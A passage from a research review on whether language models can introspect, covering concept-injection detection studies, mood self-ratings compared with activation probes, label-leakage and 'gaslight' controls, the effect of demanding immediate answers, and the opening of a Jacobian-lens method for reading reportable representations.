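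In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on examples of injections. The best, Qwen2.5-32B, went from detecting 7.9 per cent of injections to 95.5 per cent on new concepts. It named 71.2 per cent correctly and had no false positives. Supervised training can evidently teach detection when the examples contain injections, although ordinary supervised training on chat replies did not produce it in OLMo. The learned ability may be narrow, since Gemma 2 9B detected almost none of the vectors from other extraction methods when they pointed in rather different directions from the training vectors.

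### Robust and prompt-dependent results

Macar and colleagues describe detection as robust across prompts, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that balanced accuracy in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B ranged from about chance to 84 per cent depending on the prompt. The two studies differ in almost every way that could affect the results.

| | Macar and colleagues | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
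| Models | Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters |
| Injection during the answer | Yes | No, only during the first turn |
| Prompts | Seven versions of Lindsey's prompt | Four framings, each with six options for background text |
| Concepts | 500 | 9 |
| Measure | Share of sampled replies that report an injection | Probability of "yes" after "The answer is" |

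Much of the conflict comes from what "robust" covers, because detection held up when the wording around an explicit cue about injection changed but fell when the cue was removed. Gemma and Qwen3-235B both detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives, under Lindsey's original prompt, a version that offers another topic to talk about, and a version that understates how often injections happen and urges caution. All three prompts explain injection and ask about it directly. When Macar and colleagues left out the explanation and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, detection fell and false positives rose in both models. The same happened when they added hints that an injected thought feels like a word on the tip of the tongue.

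The timing of the injection probably also contributes. A vector that is still active at the answering position gives the model a more direct signal than one recovered from the cache. Rewording the prompt will matter less if the signal is strong enough to suppress the gates under most prompts, but when the signal is weak, a change in the default "no" or in what the heads read could change the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues regard the gates as a plausible counterpart to the late fading in their own models but have not tested this.

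The measures also restrict the reply differently. Gemma's successful reports often begin with an outburst such as "Oh... oh wow", which a prefilled "The answer is" prevents. When Macar and colleagues required a fixed format, detection dropped in Gemma but not in Qwen3-235B. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also used a fixed format, but still saw frequent detection in Gemma.

Differences between models are certainly part of the explanation, because they remain when the prompts and timing are the same. For example, with the accurate framing, the document about introspection helps both Qwen models but makes Llama-3.3-70B worse.

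Gemma's robustness has limits. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the same layer and also injected during the answer. Detection fell from 44.7 to 15.3 per cent when the image showed an unrelated object instead of plain grey. With a paraphrased prompt and no injection, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of the pictures of objects, and named associations such as "temptation" for an apple.

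## Whether the question itself produces the answer, March to October 2026

In an injection experiment, the researcher plants a state in the model and then asks about it. No one plants a state before asking an ordinary question about a model's inner life. If someone asks a chatbot how happy it is and it answers 7, the number may describe a state that existed before the question, or one that formed only while the model was processing the question. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic's welfare assessments of its Claude models include numeric ratings of this kind. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with measurements of the model's activations from before and after the question. They published a first version in March 2026 and had revised it by October, and the results below are from the revision. In May, Singh and colleagues asked whether a model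 needs access to its internal states to succeed in two other kinds of experiment.

### Measuring a mood before asking about it

Martorell and Bianchi used three Llama models, four Gemmas and one Qwen, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. Most topics were everyday, such as baking sourdough, and 40, such as facing three deadlines at once, were meant to evoke a particular state.

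After every reply, the researchers made a copy of the conversation and asked the model in the copy to rate how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9. They did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity. The original conversation continued without any of these questions. They also didn't use the digit the model would have written. They took the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities,

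rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

which registers shifts too small to change the written answer.

A probe, here a direction in activation space, provides an independent measure of each state. For happiness, the model answered about 20 neutral questions twice, once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. The happiness direction is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions, adjusted for how much each coordinate varies. The probe score is the projection of the residual stream onto that direction.

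The probes passed two tests that didn't involve ratings. Steering a model along a probe's direction made its replies sound happier, more focused and so on to a judge model. For the median probe, the judge picked the right reply of two in 82 per cent of cases. The probes also gave higher scores to replies a model wrote when told to be as happy as possible than to those it wrote when told the opposite. Martorell and Bianchi accept that the probes may measure something closer to the mood a text expresses than to a state independent of the text. Even so, a rating that doesn't follow the mood of the model's last reply is a poor measure of both that mood and any independent state.

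### The rating follows the state after the question

The table shows the association between the rating and the probe score for the same concept, averaged over the eight models and adjusted for the general drift over a conversation. A value of 0.33 means that when the probe score is one standard deviation higher, the rating is a third of a standard deviation higher.

| Where the probe reads the state | Happiness | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
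|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the last reply, before the question | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| At the start of the next reply in the original conversation | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| At the start of the answer to the rating question | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| At the start of the answer to a question about the reply's length | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Over all 32 combinations of model and concept, the probe score explains 1.0 per cent of the variation in the rating when taken before the question and 8.4 per cent when taken after it. Ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose over the ten turns, while the probe scores for all three fell. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply, instead of how it felt now, raised the rating's association with that reply by at most 0.05.

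The rating question also moved the probe score. The score at the start of the answer differed from the score at the start of the next ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question unrelated to feelings, about the length of the previous reply, moved the score by the same amount.

Martorell and Bianchi describe this as the question displacing the state, but the question can't have changed the earlier state, which was already in the cache. The probe is reading a new position, where the model is about to write a single digit instead of a few sentences of advice, and that difference alone could account for much of the shift. All six questions they tried asked for a digit in the same format, and all moved the scores by similar amounts and, on average, in the same direction.

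The stronger association after the question has a similar weakness. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe's direction may partly encode the digit the model is about to write, because the probe reads the state in the same pass that produces the rating. The weak association after the question about length doesn't rule this out, because the model is then about to write a different number. The low figures before the question, which are the more important result, don't have this problem.

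### Steering the rating

Changing a model's activations without changing the text should not affect the rating if it merely reflects the topic of conversation. To test this, Martorell and Bianchi steered each model along the probe's direction throughout the conversation, the question and the start of the answer. The rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average change from steering down to steering up was 2.1 points for happiness and about 1 point for the others. This is a causal link between an internal state and a report about it, which Comșa and Shanahan's light definition of introspection requires.

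The link is not always specific to the probe. In the two smallest Llamas, the researchers also steered along 20 random directions of the same length. Steering along the probe's direction moved the rating more than every random direction did in only four of eight cases. In the 1-billion-parameter model, some random directions moved ratings by almost 4 points.

Another test, in Llama-3.2-3B only, varied where in the text the steering took place. Steering from the question onwards produced 68 to 104 per cent of the full effect. Steering only the last reply shifted the probe score there by at least nine standard deviations but hardly changed the rating. Attention heads could have carried this change from the cache to the answer, but apparently either they didn't or nothing later used it. The effect comes mostly from steering at or near the position where the model answers. Steering towards happiness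 there might simply make the model output a higher digit, much as stimulating the "love" neurons produces the word "love" in Lindsey's example.

Focus was a partial exception. Steering the whole conversation before the question changed the focus rating by 0.81 points, or 29 per cent of the full effect. The focus probe is at layer 9 of 28 in this model, and the other three are at layers 14 to 16. Steering at a lower layer leaves more layers in which attention heads can read the change. This might explain the exception, but four concepts in one model are too few to tell.

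Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, by contrast, found that an injection before the question could change the answer a great deal. They told the model that someone might have tampered with it and asked about that. A casual question about happiness doesn't prompt the model to look for an earlier change, so the attention heads may form different queries. Nobody has tested this by giving both questions to the same model with the same injection. The effect may also depend on which internal state the question is about. Martorell and Bianchi point to *How Do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), which found that a model estimates its confidence while writing an answer and stores the estimate until someone asks for it.

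### Which state the number describes

A rating of happiness should follow the happiness probe more closely than the other three. Martorell and Bianchi read all four probes after the question and found that the matching probe had the strongest association with the rating in 9 of 32 combinations, compared with 8 expected by chance. Associations with the matching probe were slightly larger than under a shuffled assignment, so the ratings carry some specific information. But in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe. Overlap between the probes explains little of this mismatch.

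The ratings were also not very specific to the model. Its ratings of how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed had associations of 0.27 to 0.38 with its ratings of itself. For its ratings of "the assistant", meaning itself in the third person, the range was 0.31 to 0.44. Much of a self-rating may therefore be a judgement about the conversation as a whole.

Larger models were better at separating their own ratings from the user's, and their ratings of different concepts were more distinct. But the association between ratings and the state before the question didn't grow with size in either the Llama or the Gemma family. The match between a rating and its own probe didn't improve with size either, and in Gemma it became slightly worse. The study covered only three Llamas and four Gemmas, all compressed to 4-bit precision, so it doesn't show what happens in far larger models.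 Martorell and Bianchi conclude that nobody should treat a rating as a measure of a state unless it has been shown to follow the state as it was before the question. This is a reasonable demand given their evidence, and no rating they tested meets it well.

### Labels that the text gives away

Singh and colleagues raise a different doubt, which is that a report can match an internal state because both depend on the same visible text. They illustrate this with a method called biofeedback, named after the technique in which people watch a readout of their own heart rate or brain activity.

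In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave a model short first-person sentences, some of which describe a moral wrong. They scored each sentence by projecting the model's activations onto a chosen direction, then labeled it according to whether the score was high or low. The model then saw a list of labeled sentences and had to label a new one. Its accuracy was well above chance, which they took as a sign that it can monitor its own activations.

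Singh and colleagues took one of their directions from a classifier trained to recognise the moral wrongs. A model could therefore succeed by matching one label to bad behaviour, without using the activations that produced the labels. To remove this cue, they shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier. This still gives a definite direction in the model's activation space, but the direction no longer corresponds to anything obvious in the sentences. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and 70B fell close to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

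Other directions came from principal component analysis, which needs no moral labels. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the averaged word embeddings, before any layer had processed them. The classifier predicted the labels about as well as the full model did from its examples.

They found the same weakness in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). In that paper, each prompt contradicts a known fact, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. The labels sort candidate answers into three bands by how often the researchers could recover each one from the model's hidden states. The table shows accuracy on a test set with equal numbers in each band, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

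| Labels to predict | Llama 3-70B | Classifier on two words | Gemma 3-27B | Classifier on two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the true answer | 47% | 49% | 45% | 53% |
| Strength of the false answer | 39% | 51% | 41% | 50% |

The classifier receives only the embeddings of the subject and the false answer, "France" and "Rome", and not the sentence that creates the conflict. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, since it was trained on 450 cases and the models were given 30 examples. The comparison still shows that good performance on this task doesn't require access to hidden states.

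These controls undermine the original evidence, but they don't show that models lack access to their activations. A direction from shuffled labels is arbitrary, and a model might be able to monitor meaningful directions even if it can't find an arbitrary one from a few hundred examples. Singh and colleagues agree that their results leave this possibility open.

Their formal condition for privileged access also needs a looser reading than its wording suggests. For a text t, hidden states h(t) and a label y, they require the mutual information I(t; y) to be low and I(h(t); y) to be high. But without an injection, the text and the fixed weights determine the hidden states completely, so

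I(h(t); y) ≤ I(t; y)

and the condition can never hold. The useful version is that an outsider should be unable to work out the label from the text with a similar amount of effort. Concept injection avoids this difficulty, because the experimenter changes h while t stays the same. Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey's test therefore satisfies privileged access by construction.

### Injected thoughts and planted obsessions

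They object that the model in the injection test may notice only that something is odd. They added trials without injection, called the gaslight condition, where the prompt begins by telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept, can't stop thinking about it and must bring it up in every response.

When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on none of the clean trials, 10.9 per cent of the injected trials and 48.5 per cent of the gaslight trials. The gaslight text therefore prompted such reports far more often than a real injection did. Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever reported an injection in any condition.

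In the two-way test, a gaslighted model that reports a thought about the concept may be right about the thought and wrong only about how it got there. Lindsey's aquarium experiment showed that telling a model to think about something strengthens that concept in its activations. The two-way test offers no better answer, so Singh and colleagues also ran a version with manipulation of the prompt as a third option. With one of that version's two wordings, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows.

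| What the experimenters did | Answer: nothing | Answer: injected thought | Answer: manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the text about an obsession | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model is clearly sensitive to the injection, since "nothing" answers drop from 66 to 22 per cent. But when it reports that something happened, it attributes this to an injection only 52 per cent of the time on injected trials, compared with 38 per cent on gaslight trials. The difference is small given how much the results vary between concepts, which supports the conclusion that the model can't reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial.

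The last row is odd because a reader with no access to the activations could see the text about an obsession and identify the manipulation at once, yet Llama did so only 27.7 per cent of the time. A lack of introspection alone can't explain these mistakes. Llama may not have understood the options, or may not have connected them with the text above. Gemma, given the third option, mostly answered that nothing had happened. The test shows that these models can't identify where an oddity came from, but if a model did pass, half its success might come from reading the text.

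### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. They count a report of an internal change as introspective if it is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change.

Zou and colleagues also dispute that the detector is generic. In their task of finding the altered token among ten, they replaced the concept vectors with random directions of the same length. Qwen3-4B then named a position on 3.4 per cent of trials, against 3.3 per cent of clean ones, and Llama and Gemma did so slightly less often than on clean trials. A detector that responded to any large disturbance would have reacted, so such a detector is unlikely, at least in these models. Like the noise control of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, however, this test does not rule out a detector that responds to unusual but meaningful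 activity. The comparison is also uneven, because Zou and colleagues selected the concepts for being easy to locate but did not select the random directions.

In another control, they changed one of the ten words and injected nothing. The models picked out the changed word at most 11 per cent of the time, roughly the rate for guessing among the ten positions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the confusion that Singh and colleagues found, because the list consists of unrelated words and another unrelated word doesn't stand out. Typing errors do stand out, and in Godet's version of the task they drew the models' answers more strongly than an injection did. The evidence so far favours Singh and colleagues' finding that models which notice an injection often can't distinguish it from odd text.

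Researchers could test whether one mechanism detects both injections and odd text by disabling the components behind injection reports and checking whether the model also stops detecting odd text. If it still detected the text, the injection detector would be specific to altered activations.

The other factual question is whether anything in the model represents its own processing. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for separate circuits and characteristic failures as evidence of the second-order computation they require. A failure in the first-order process makes the answer wrong, while a failure in the monitoring alone leaves the answer right but makes the model's confidence in it wrong. They regard the circuit Macar and colleagues found as a step in this direction, but think it could equally belong to a first-order anomaly detector.

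Zou and colleagues could suppress the model's report of a change while the model still had information about where the change was, which suggests a stage between the change and the answer. This separates two parts of one report, but their experiment couldn't separate a task from the monitoring of that task, because the model's only task was to report.

The two groups could agree on all these facts and still disagree about what counts as introspection. Suppose a model has a dedicated detector for altered activations that feeds its reports through several intermediate steps, but nothing in the model represents those activations as its own. The model has introspective access by Zou and colleagues' criteria, but Singh and colleagues would call it a sensor. Singh and colleagues' rule that prints "my activations were altered" above a certain threshold is harder to classify by Zou and colleagues'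 criteria. Its report is grounded and internal, so the classification depends on whether a threshold is a direct translation. Zou and colleagues don't say how much processing has to come between a change and a report before the translation counts as indirect.

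## What changes when the model must answer immediately, March to August 2026

Experimenters often make a model answer immediately so that it can't reach the right answer indirectly. For example, Lindsey told the model to answer immediately in his thought-and-text test, and the Opus models did worse without that instruction. But an answer can be immediate in three senses, and each prevents a different indirect way of reaching the answer.

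| What the experimenter requires | What this removes | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning before the answer | Self-simulation, in which the model writes out what it would do and reads off the result | Extra computation that some correct reports may need |
| An answer in the first token, or a score that counts only the first token | Clues in the model's own reply, such as a stray concept word | Anything that takes several words to emerge |
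| A question directly after the intervention | Fading of the signal, and interference from text in between | Evidence that the state lasts |

Written reasoning gives a model more computation as well as a text to read, because each token it writes starts a new pass through all the layers. A model that must answer immediately has only the pass that produces the answer and whatever earlier positions have stored. It could still simulate itself by working out what it would write within a single pass. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility about earlier research on models that predict their own behaviour. They would count such a simulation as privileged access, but not as the second-order computation they require.

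Scoring only the first token excludes replies like the one in which Opus 4.1 wrote "amphitheaters" and then changed its answer to yes. It also removes the need to steer the model while it writes. In all but one of their models, Singh and colleagues stopped steering at the end of the prompt, because steering the reply made it unintelligible. They could still repeat Lindsey's test, since the first token of the reply contains the model's answer. Zou and colleagues also score a single token. However, a lone "yes" could easily result from the general shift towards "yes" that Hahami and colleagues measured in Llama.

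When a question comes directly after the intervention, the signal has no time to fade. But if the intervention is still active, it also disturbs the model's reading of the question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid this by removing the vector a turn earlier. Their test is still immediate in the other two senses, because the model writes nothing and they score one token. In Lindsey's main test, the vector is active throughout, but the model can write at any length.

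### Predicting an answer without writing it

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, make the ban on reasoning part of their definition of introspection. A model is introspective about a property of what it would write, such as the second word of its answer, if it can compute that property directly and accurately. Their example prompt ends with "Answer immediately without any thinking", so that the model can't write the answer first and then look up the second word. The test prompts they list use other wordings, such as an instruction not to think step by step.

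They tested ten or so models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, on four tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Predict the k-th word it would write in answer to a question | 200 |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict the probabilities it would give to two options after reasoning | 196 |
| Prompt reconstruction | Pick the paraphrased question that produced one of its own answers | 200 |
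| Heads Up | Write ten clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word | 200 |

Scores on word prediction ranged from 38.2 to 60.4 per cent, while every model scored above 90 per cent on Heads Up. Some of the word predictions are easy because k can be 1 (the appendix gives it as 1, 2 or 3), and a model can predict its first word with much the same computation that would produce it.

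To test for privileged access, Naphade and colleagues also had the models predict each other. On average, a model predicted itself better than the others predicted it (p = 0.021), but the advantage probably doesn't hold on every task. The self-introspection row in their results seems to average the models' scores on themselves, while the other rows seem to give each model's average over all targets. If so, self-prediction scored higher on word prediction (54.6 to 52.3 per cent) and the dilemmas (68.7 to 62.5), but lower on prompt reconstruction (39.1 to 43.4) and slightly lower on Heads Up.

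The dilemmas come closest to testing what a model can foresee without reasoning. Naphade and colleagues let the model reason about each dilemma ten times and averaged the resulting probabilities, p. They also collected its prediction of that outcome, p′, and its direct answer without reasoning, p*. To compare them, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = the sum over both options of p × ln(p / q)

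which is zero when q equals p and grows quickly when q gives a low probability to something that p makes likely. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the prediction was much closer to the reasoned outcome than the direct answer was. They conclude that the model has latent access to its long-term behaviour.

A simpler explanation is that asking for a prediction makes the model less confident. Suppose reasoning leads to 60 per cent for option A, and the direct answer is 95 per cent for A. The divergence is 0.56. A model that answered 50 per cent without knowing anything would score 0.02, even though the direct answer at least favoured the right option. Naphade and colleagues don't report how a constant 50 per cent would score, a comparison that would show whether the model foresees the result of its reasoning or is only being cautious.

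They also looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B. Using the logit lens, they found that the prediction and the direct answer diverged at layer 60. At that layer, attention from the last token was spread more widely when the model was predicting, which they call attention diffusion. Putting the wider attention pattern into the direct run reproduced 23.9 per cent of the shift in the logits. But the prediction prompt is also longer, and attention weights must sum to one, so the extra tokens may account for some of the spread.

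None of this measures the effect of the instruction to answer immediately, because Naphade and colleagues use it as a control in all the predictions. They leave the effect of allowing reasoning to later research. No published experiment seems to have varied only this instruction while keeping the injection and the question the same. The closest comparison is Lindsey's remark about the Opus models, which includes no figures. The instruction could have helped his models by preventing them from abandoning a correct answer as they reasoned, or simply by making them name a word instead of discussing whether they have thoughts.

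### Detection comes before the right name

There is much better evidence on how quickly the parts of a report appear. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's main experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B, using his 50 concepts and 771 other nouns. They varied the injection layer and strength, and ran 61,575 injected trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama. The rates below exclude garbled and off-topic replies.

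| | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, from the worst layer to the best | 3.6 to 53.9% | 4.3 to 31.7% |
| Correct identification, from the worst layer to the best | 1.3 to 13.9% | 0.7 to 12.9% |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something happened but not what. On this view, when a model names the right concept, the vector has made it say the word. Wrong guesses should then look like defaults, and the results fit this prediction. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess in both models, and helpful-only Opus 4 had also favoured it on clean trials. With "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses were still more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts injected on those trials.

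It is unclear why the models guess "apple". When asked to name a word with no injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent. Llama gives it only 0.01 per cent, yet still guesses it more often than any other word after an injection. The injection prompt alone does not make "apple" likely in Qwen, since without a vector the word's probability never exceeded 0.014 per cent at any layer.

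The argument from wrong guesses has a weakness. The grading model had instructions to be very lenient and accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, so "hamburger" would count as correct for "food". Because near misses counted as correct, the remaining wrong guesses were bound to look unrelated to the injected concept. Even with this leniency, neither model named more than 14 per cent of concepts at any layer.

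The timing of the words supports the argument more directly. Lederman and Mahowald ran five repetitions on Qwen with injections at layers 20 to 35 and recorded how far into each reply the guessed concept first appeared. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, regardless of the injection layer. Correct guesses appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. For one setting, they also had a model grade 2,915 replies word by word. Qwen's answer on whether it detected an injection usually came first, often with the first token, followed by wrong concept names and then correct ones.

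A test that scores only the first token can therefore capture much of these models' ability to detect a concept, but very little of their ability to identify it. If they had to name the concept immediately, they would probably answer "apple" more often. But the later names are weaker evidence of introspection, because the vector was still active while the model wrote and could have pushed the reply towards its concept over the course of 43 words.

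### Priming, and steering that stops early

In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald changed the model's scripted acknowledgement of the set-up from "Ok." to the concept itself, such as "Bread.", so the word appeared in the conversation before the question. This hint never led either model to claim an injection on clean trials. On injected trials it improved both detection and identification, but it improved identification more at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gain in identification was from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, and the largest in detection was from 22.7 to 34.1 per cent. In Llama, the largest gains were from 8.1 to 17.4 per cent in identification and from 28.7 to 36.5 per cent in detection.

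They take this as a sign that the two abilities have different mechanisms. The result shows that naming can improve a lot while detection improves only a little. But a written hint would help with naming under almost any theory, including one where the model has a faint impression of the concept and the hint confirms it.

They then stopped steering Qwen at the end of the user's question, so the vector was inactive during the reply. Detection hardly changed, so attention heads must have carried enough of the injection from the cache to produce a "yes". Mentions of the injected concept fell sharply for injections at layers 50 to 90, as expected if the vector had been supplying the word during the reply.

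For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping early did not significantly change how often the concept came up, so the content must have reached those replies through the cache as well. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues likewise found that the cache preserves information about which concept they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such information may persist even if the introspective mechanism can't access it. That is possible, but then "content-agnostic" describes only the detector, which leaves open which other parts of the model, if any, can use the content.

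### A verdict that comes too early

Requiring the verdict first can also hide a detection completely. In the experiments on Gemma-3-27B with a grey image, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had the model fill in three fields in this order: what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. The model correctly reported and named the injected concept, without claiming to see it, on 34.7 per cent of trials. When they put the question about the injection first, the rate fell to zero.

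The researchers injected the vector only from the start of the model's turn, so a model that gave its verdict early was also exposed to the vector for less time. To test whether this was why early verdicts rarely succeeded, they forced the model to write 2, 6 or 11 tokens under injection before giving its verdict. The success rate stayed at 0.7 per cent, so a lack of time or steered text didn't explain the failures.

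Changing the model's activations did restore the reports. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used half of the concepts to compute a direction at layer 45 that separates trials where the model leans towards "yes" from those where it leans towards "no". They added this direction while the model answered about the other half, with the verdict still first. The model then reported an injection on 80 per cent of trials and named the concept correctly on 38.7 per cent, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. The direction contains nothing about any particular concept, so the model must have had the concept available and suppressed the "yes". With the original order of fields, however, the same direction raised false alarms to 83 per cent, so it can't be used as a general method for finding detections that the model doesn't report.

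Lederman and Mahowald found similar suppression in their two models. On trials where the model coherently denied an injection, the logit lens showed the ratio of "yes" to "no" rising in the middle layers, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000 compared with clean trials, then falling near the end. A first-token "no" is therefore weak evidence that the model did not detect the injection.

It is still unclear why describing the image first helps Gemma. Reordering the fields changes the instructions as well as the timing, because the model reads the whole list before answering.

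### The effect of a longer prompt

Lederman and Mahowald originally drew a stronger conclusion, which they later withdrew. It rested on a control in which the model read a transcript of the injection test being run on another model and had to say whether the researcher had injected a thought into that other model. The transcript contains no clue, so any "yes" reflects the vector's effect on the model reading it. At many layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself, which suggests that the vector makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to this kind of question and that little introspection is involved.

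At some early layers, though, Qwen said yes much more often about itself than in the third-person control. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence for direct access, meaning that the model consults its own state rather than inferring an injection from something else. But the third-person prompt was also longer, so they wrote first-person versions of it, in which the transcript was of a conversation with "yourself". Detection at the early layers fell to about the level of the third-person control. The result was the same whether they asked what the model believed based on the conversation or what it detected based on its "current internals".

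The researchers also shortened the third-person prompt. In the short version, the researcher speaks to two models, called Qwen and Chat, and asks Qwen whether it detects a thought injected into Chat. Qwen said yes about Chat far more often than it had with the long prompt, though often still less than it did about itself. Lederman and Mahowald think the remaining gap supports direct access, but they are less confident than before because the results depend on the prompt's wording and the second role is unfamiliar.

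They attribute the original gap to the length of the prompt, but length may not be the whole explanation. The long first-person prompt has roughly 160 words and the original about 100, and it also turns a live exchange into a quoted one, puts everything into a single message and asks about the injection as a past event. The short version with Qwen and Chat reverses these changes as well as being shorter. Padding the live dialogue with irrelevant text would isolate the effect of length. Vogel's lorem ipsum test did something like this, and the extra text seemed to strengthen the effect of the injection, but she had steered the model over the padding too.

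Other controls do not rule out some introspection. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed on 29 per cent of trials to feel that it had hands, and on 16.3 per cent of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates are too high to ignore, but they are lower than the rate at which it reported injected thoughts in the same settings. On unrelated factual questions, the injections mostly shifted answers towards "no". Some of the detection therefore seems specific to the question, but how much depends on which comparison one trusts.

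### Asking at once, later, or not at all

The third sense of "immediate" concerns the time between the intervention and the question. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, set out to vary it. He takes items from ordinary benchmarks, such as grade-school arithmetic, alters part of the model's computation while it processes an item, and asks whether anything changed. Each altered run has a matching sham run, with the same item and question but no alteration. He measures how well the reports tell the two apart by

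d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, F is the same share for sham runs, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that always says yes, or always no, scores zero.

Ferrara designed three versions, which he calls tracks. The figures come from a set of experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

| Track | The question | Result |
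|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Directly after the intervention, before the model has written anything | d′ = 0.017 over 508 pairs |
| Delayed, as he ran it | Equally early, but without the benchmark item in view | d′ = 0.026 over 605 pairs |
| Spontaneous | An invitation to reflect, with no introspective question | 1,344 runs, not analysed |

Both scores are indistinguishable from zero. If a model falsely reported a change in half of the sham runs, a d′ of 0.017 would mean that it reported one in 50.7 per cent of the altered runs. The two scores also cannot show whether the signal fades, because the delayed track involved no delay. The design has the model finish its task before the question comes, but in the version Ferrara ran, he only hid the task and the model's output, so the comparison is about what the model can see. He acknowledges this and draws no conclusion about decay.

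Removing the intervention before the model read the question made no difference either. A larger set of 11,216 pairs from two of the models, all with immediate questions, gave much the same result. The probability that an altered run received a higher detection score than its sham was 0.5007, counting ties as half, compared with 0.5 for chance.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy at the layer of the intervention and without error in later layers, so the information was there to report. A copy of the model that Ferrara had fine-tuned to report such changes was right on all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials. The ordinary version denied any change every time, but when asked how confident it was in that denial, it gave an average of 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 without one. This difference in confidence was clear in only one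 of the eight models he tested.

Ferrara concludes that current open-weight models can't introspect on this kind of event, but his results contradict the successful injection experiments less directly than this conclusion suggests. He silenced, scaled, replaced or added noise to activations, or altered attention heads and learned features. None of these changes introduces a recognisable concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random noise hardly changed their model's answers, while concept vectors changed them a lot. Ferrara's largest model also has only about 15 billion parameters, and most of the successful experiments used larger ones.

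His study also shows that limiting the length of a reply can prevent a model from answering. He allowed most models 128 tokens. Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers, used them up on reasoning and gave a usable report in 5 of 384 trials, so he left it out. A distilled DeepSeek model had 512 tokens and still lost most of its trials in the same way. For models like these, cutting the reply short isn't the same as asking for an answer without reasoning.

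The spontaneous track would have been the most interesting, because the model had to mention a disturbance without being asked. But the models mostly kept reasoning about the benchmark item, and Ferrara's design produced no matched pairs to score. He searched the replies for words that suggest a disturbance and found them as often in sham runs as in altered ones. He left the proper analysis for later because it would need human raters to distinguish remarks about disturbed processing from ordinary talk about a hard problem.

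## How the question changes what becomes reportable, July 2026

Ferrara could search his models' replies for unprompted remarks about a disturbance, but a reply can't show what a model was ready to say and left out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), by an Anthropic team that included Lindsey, proposed a way to read this from the activations and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team found that a question can change whether the model holds information in a form it can report, even when the model uses that information with or without the question.

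### Measuring what a model is ready to say

They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each output of a function for a small change in each input. Here the input is the residual stream h at one layer and position t, and the output is the stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over 1,000 ordinary texts:

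J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last steps, a normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the final stream into logits:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

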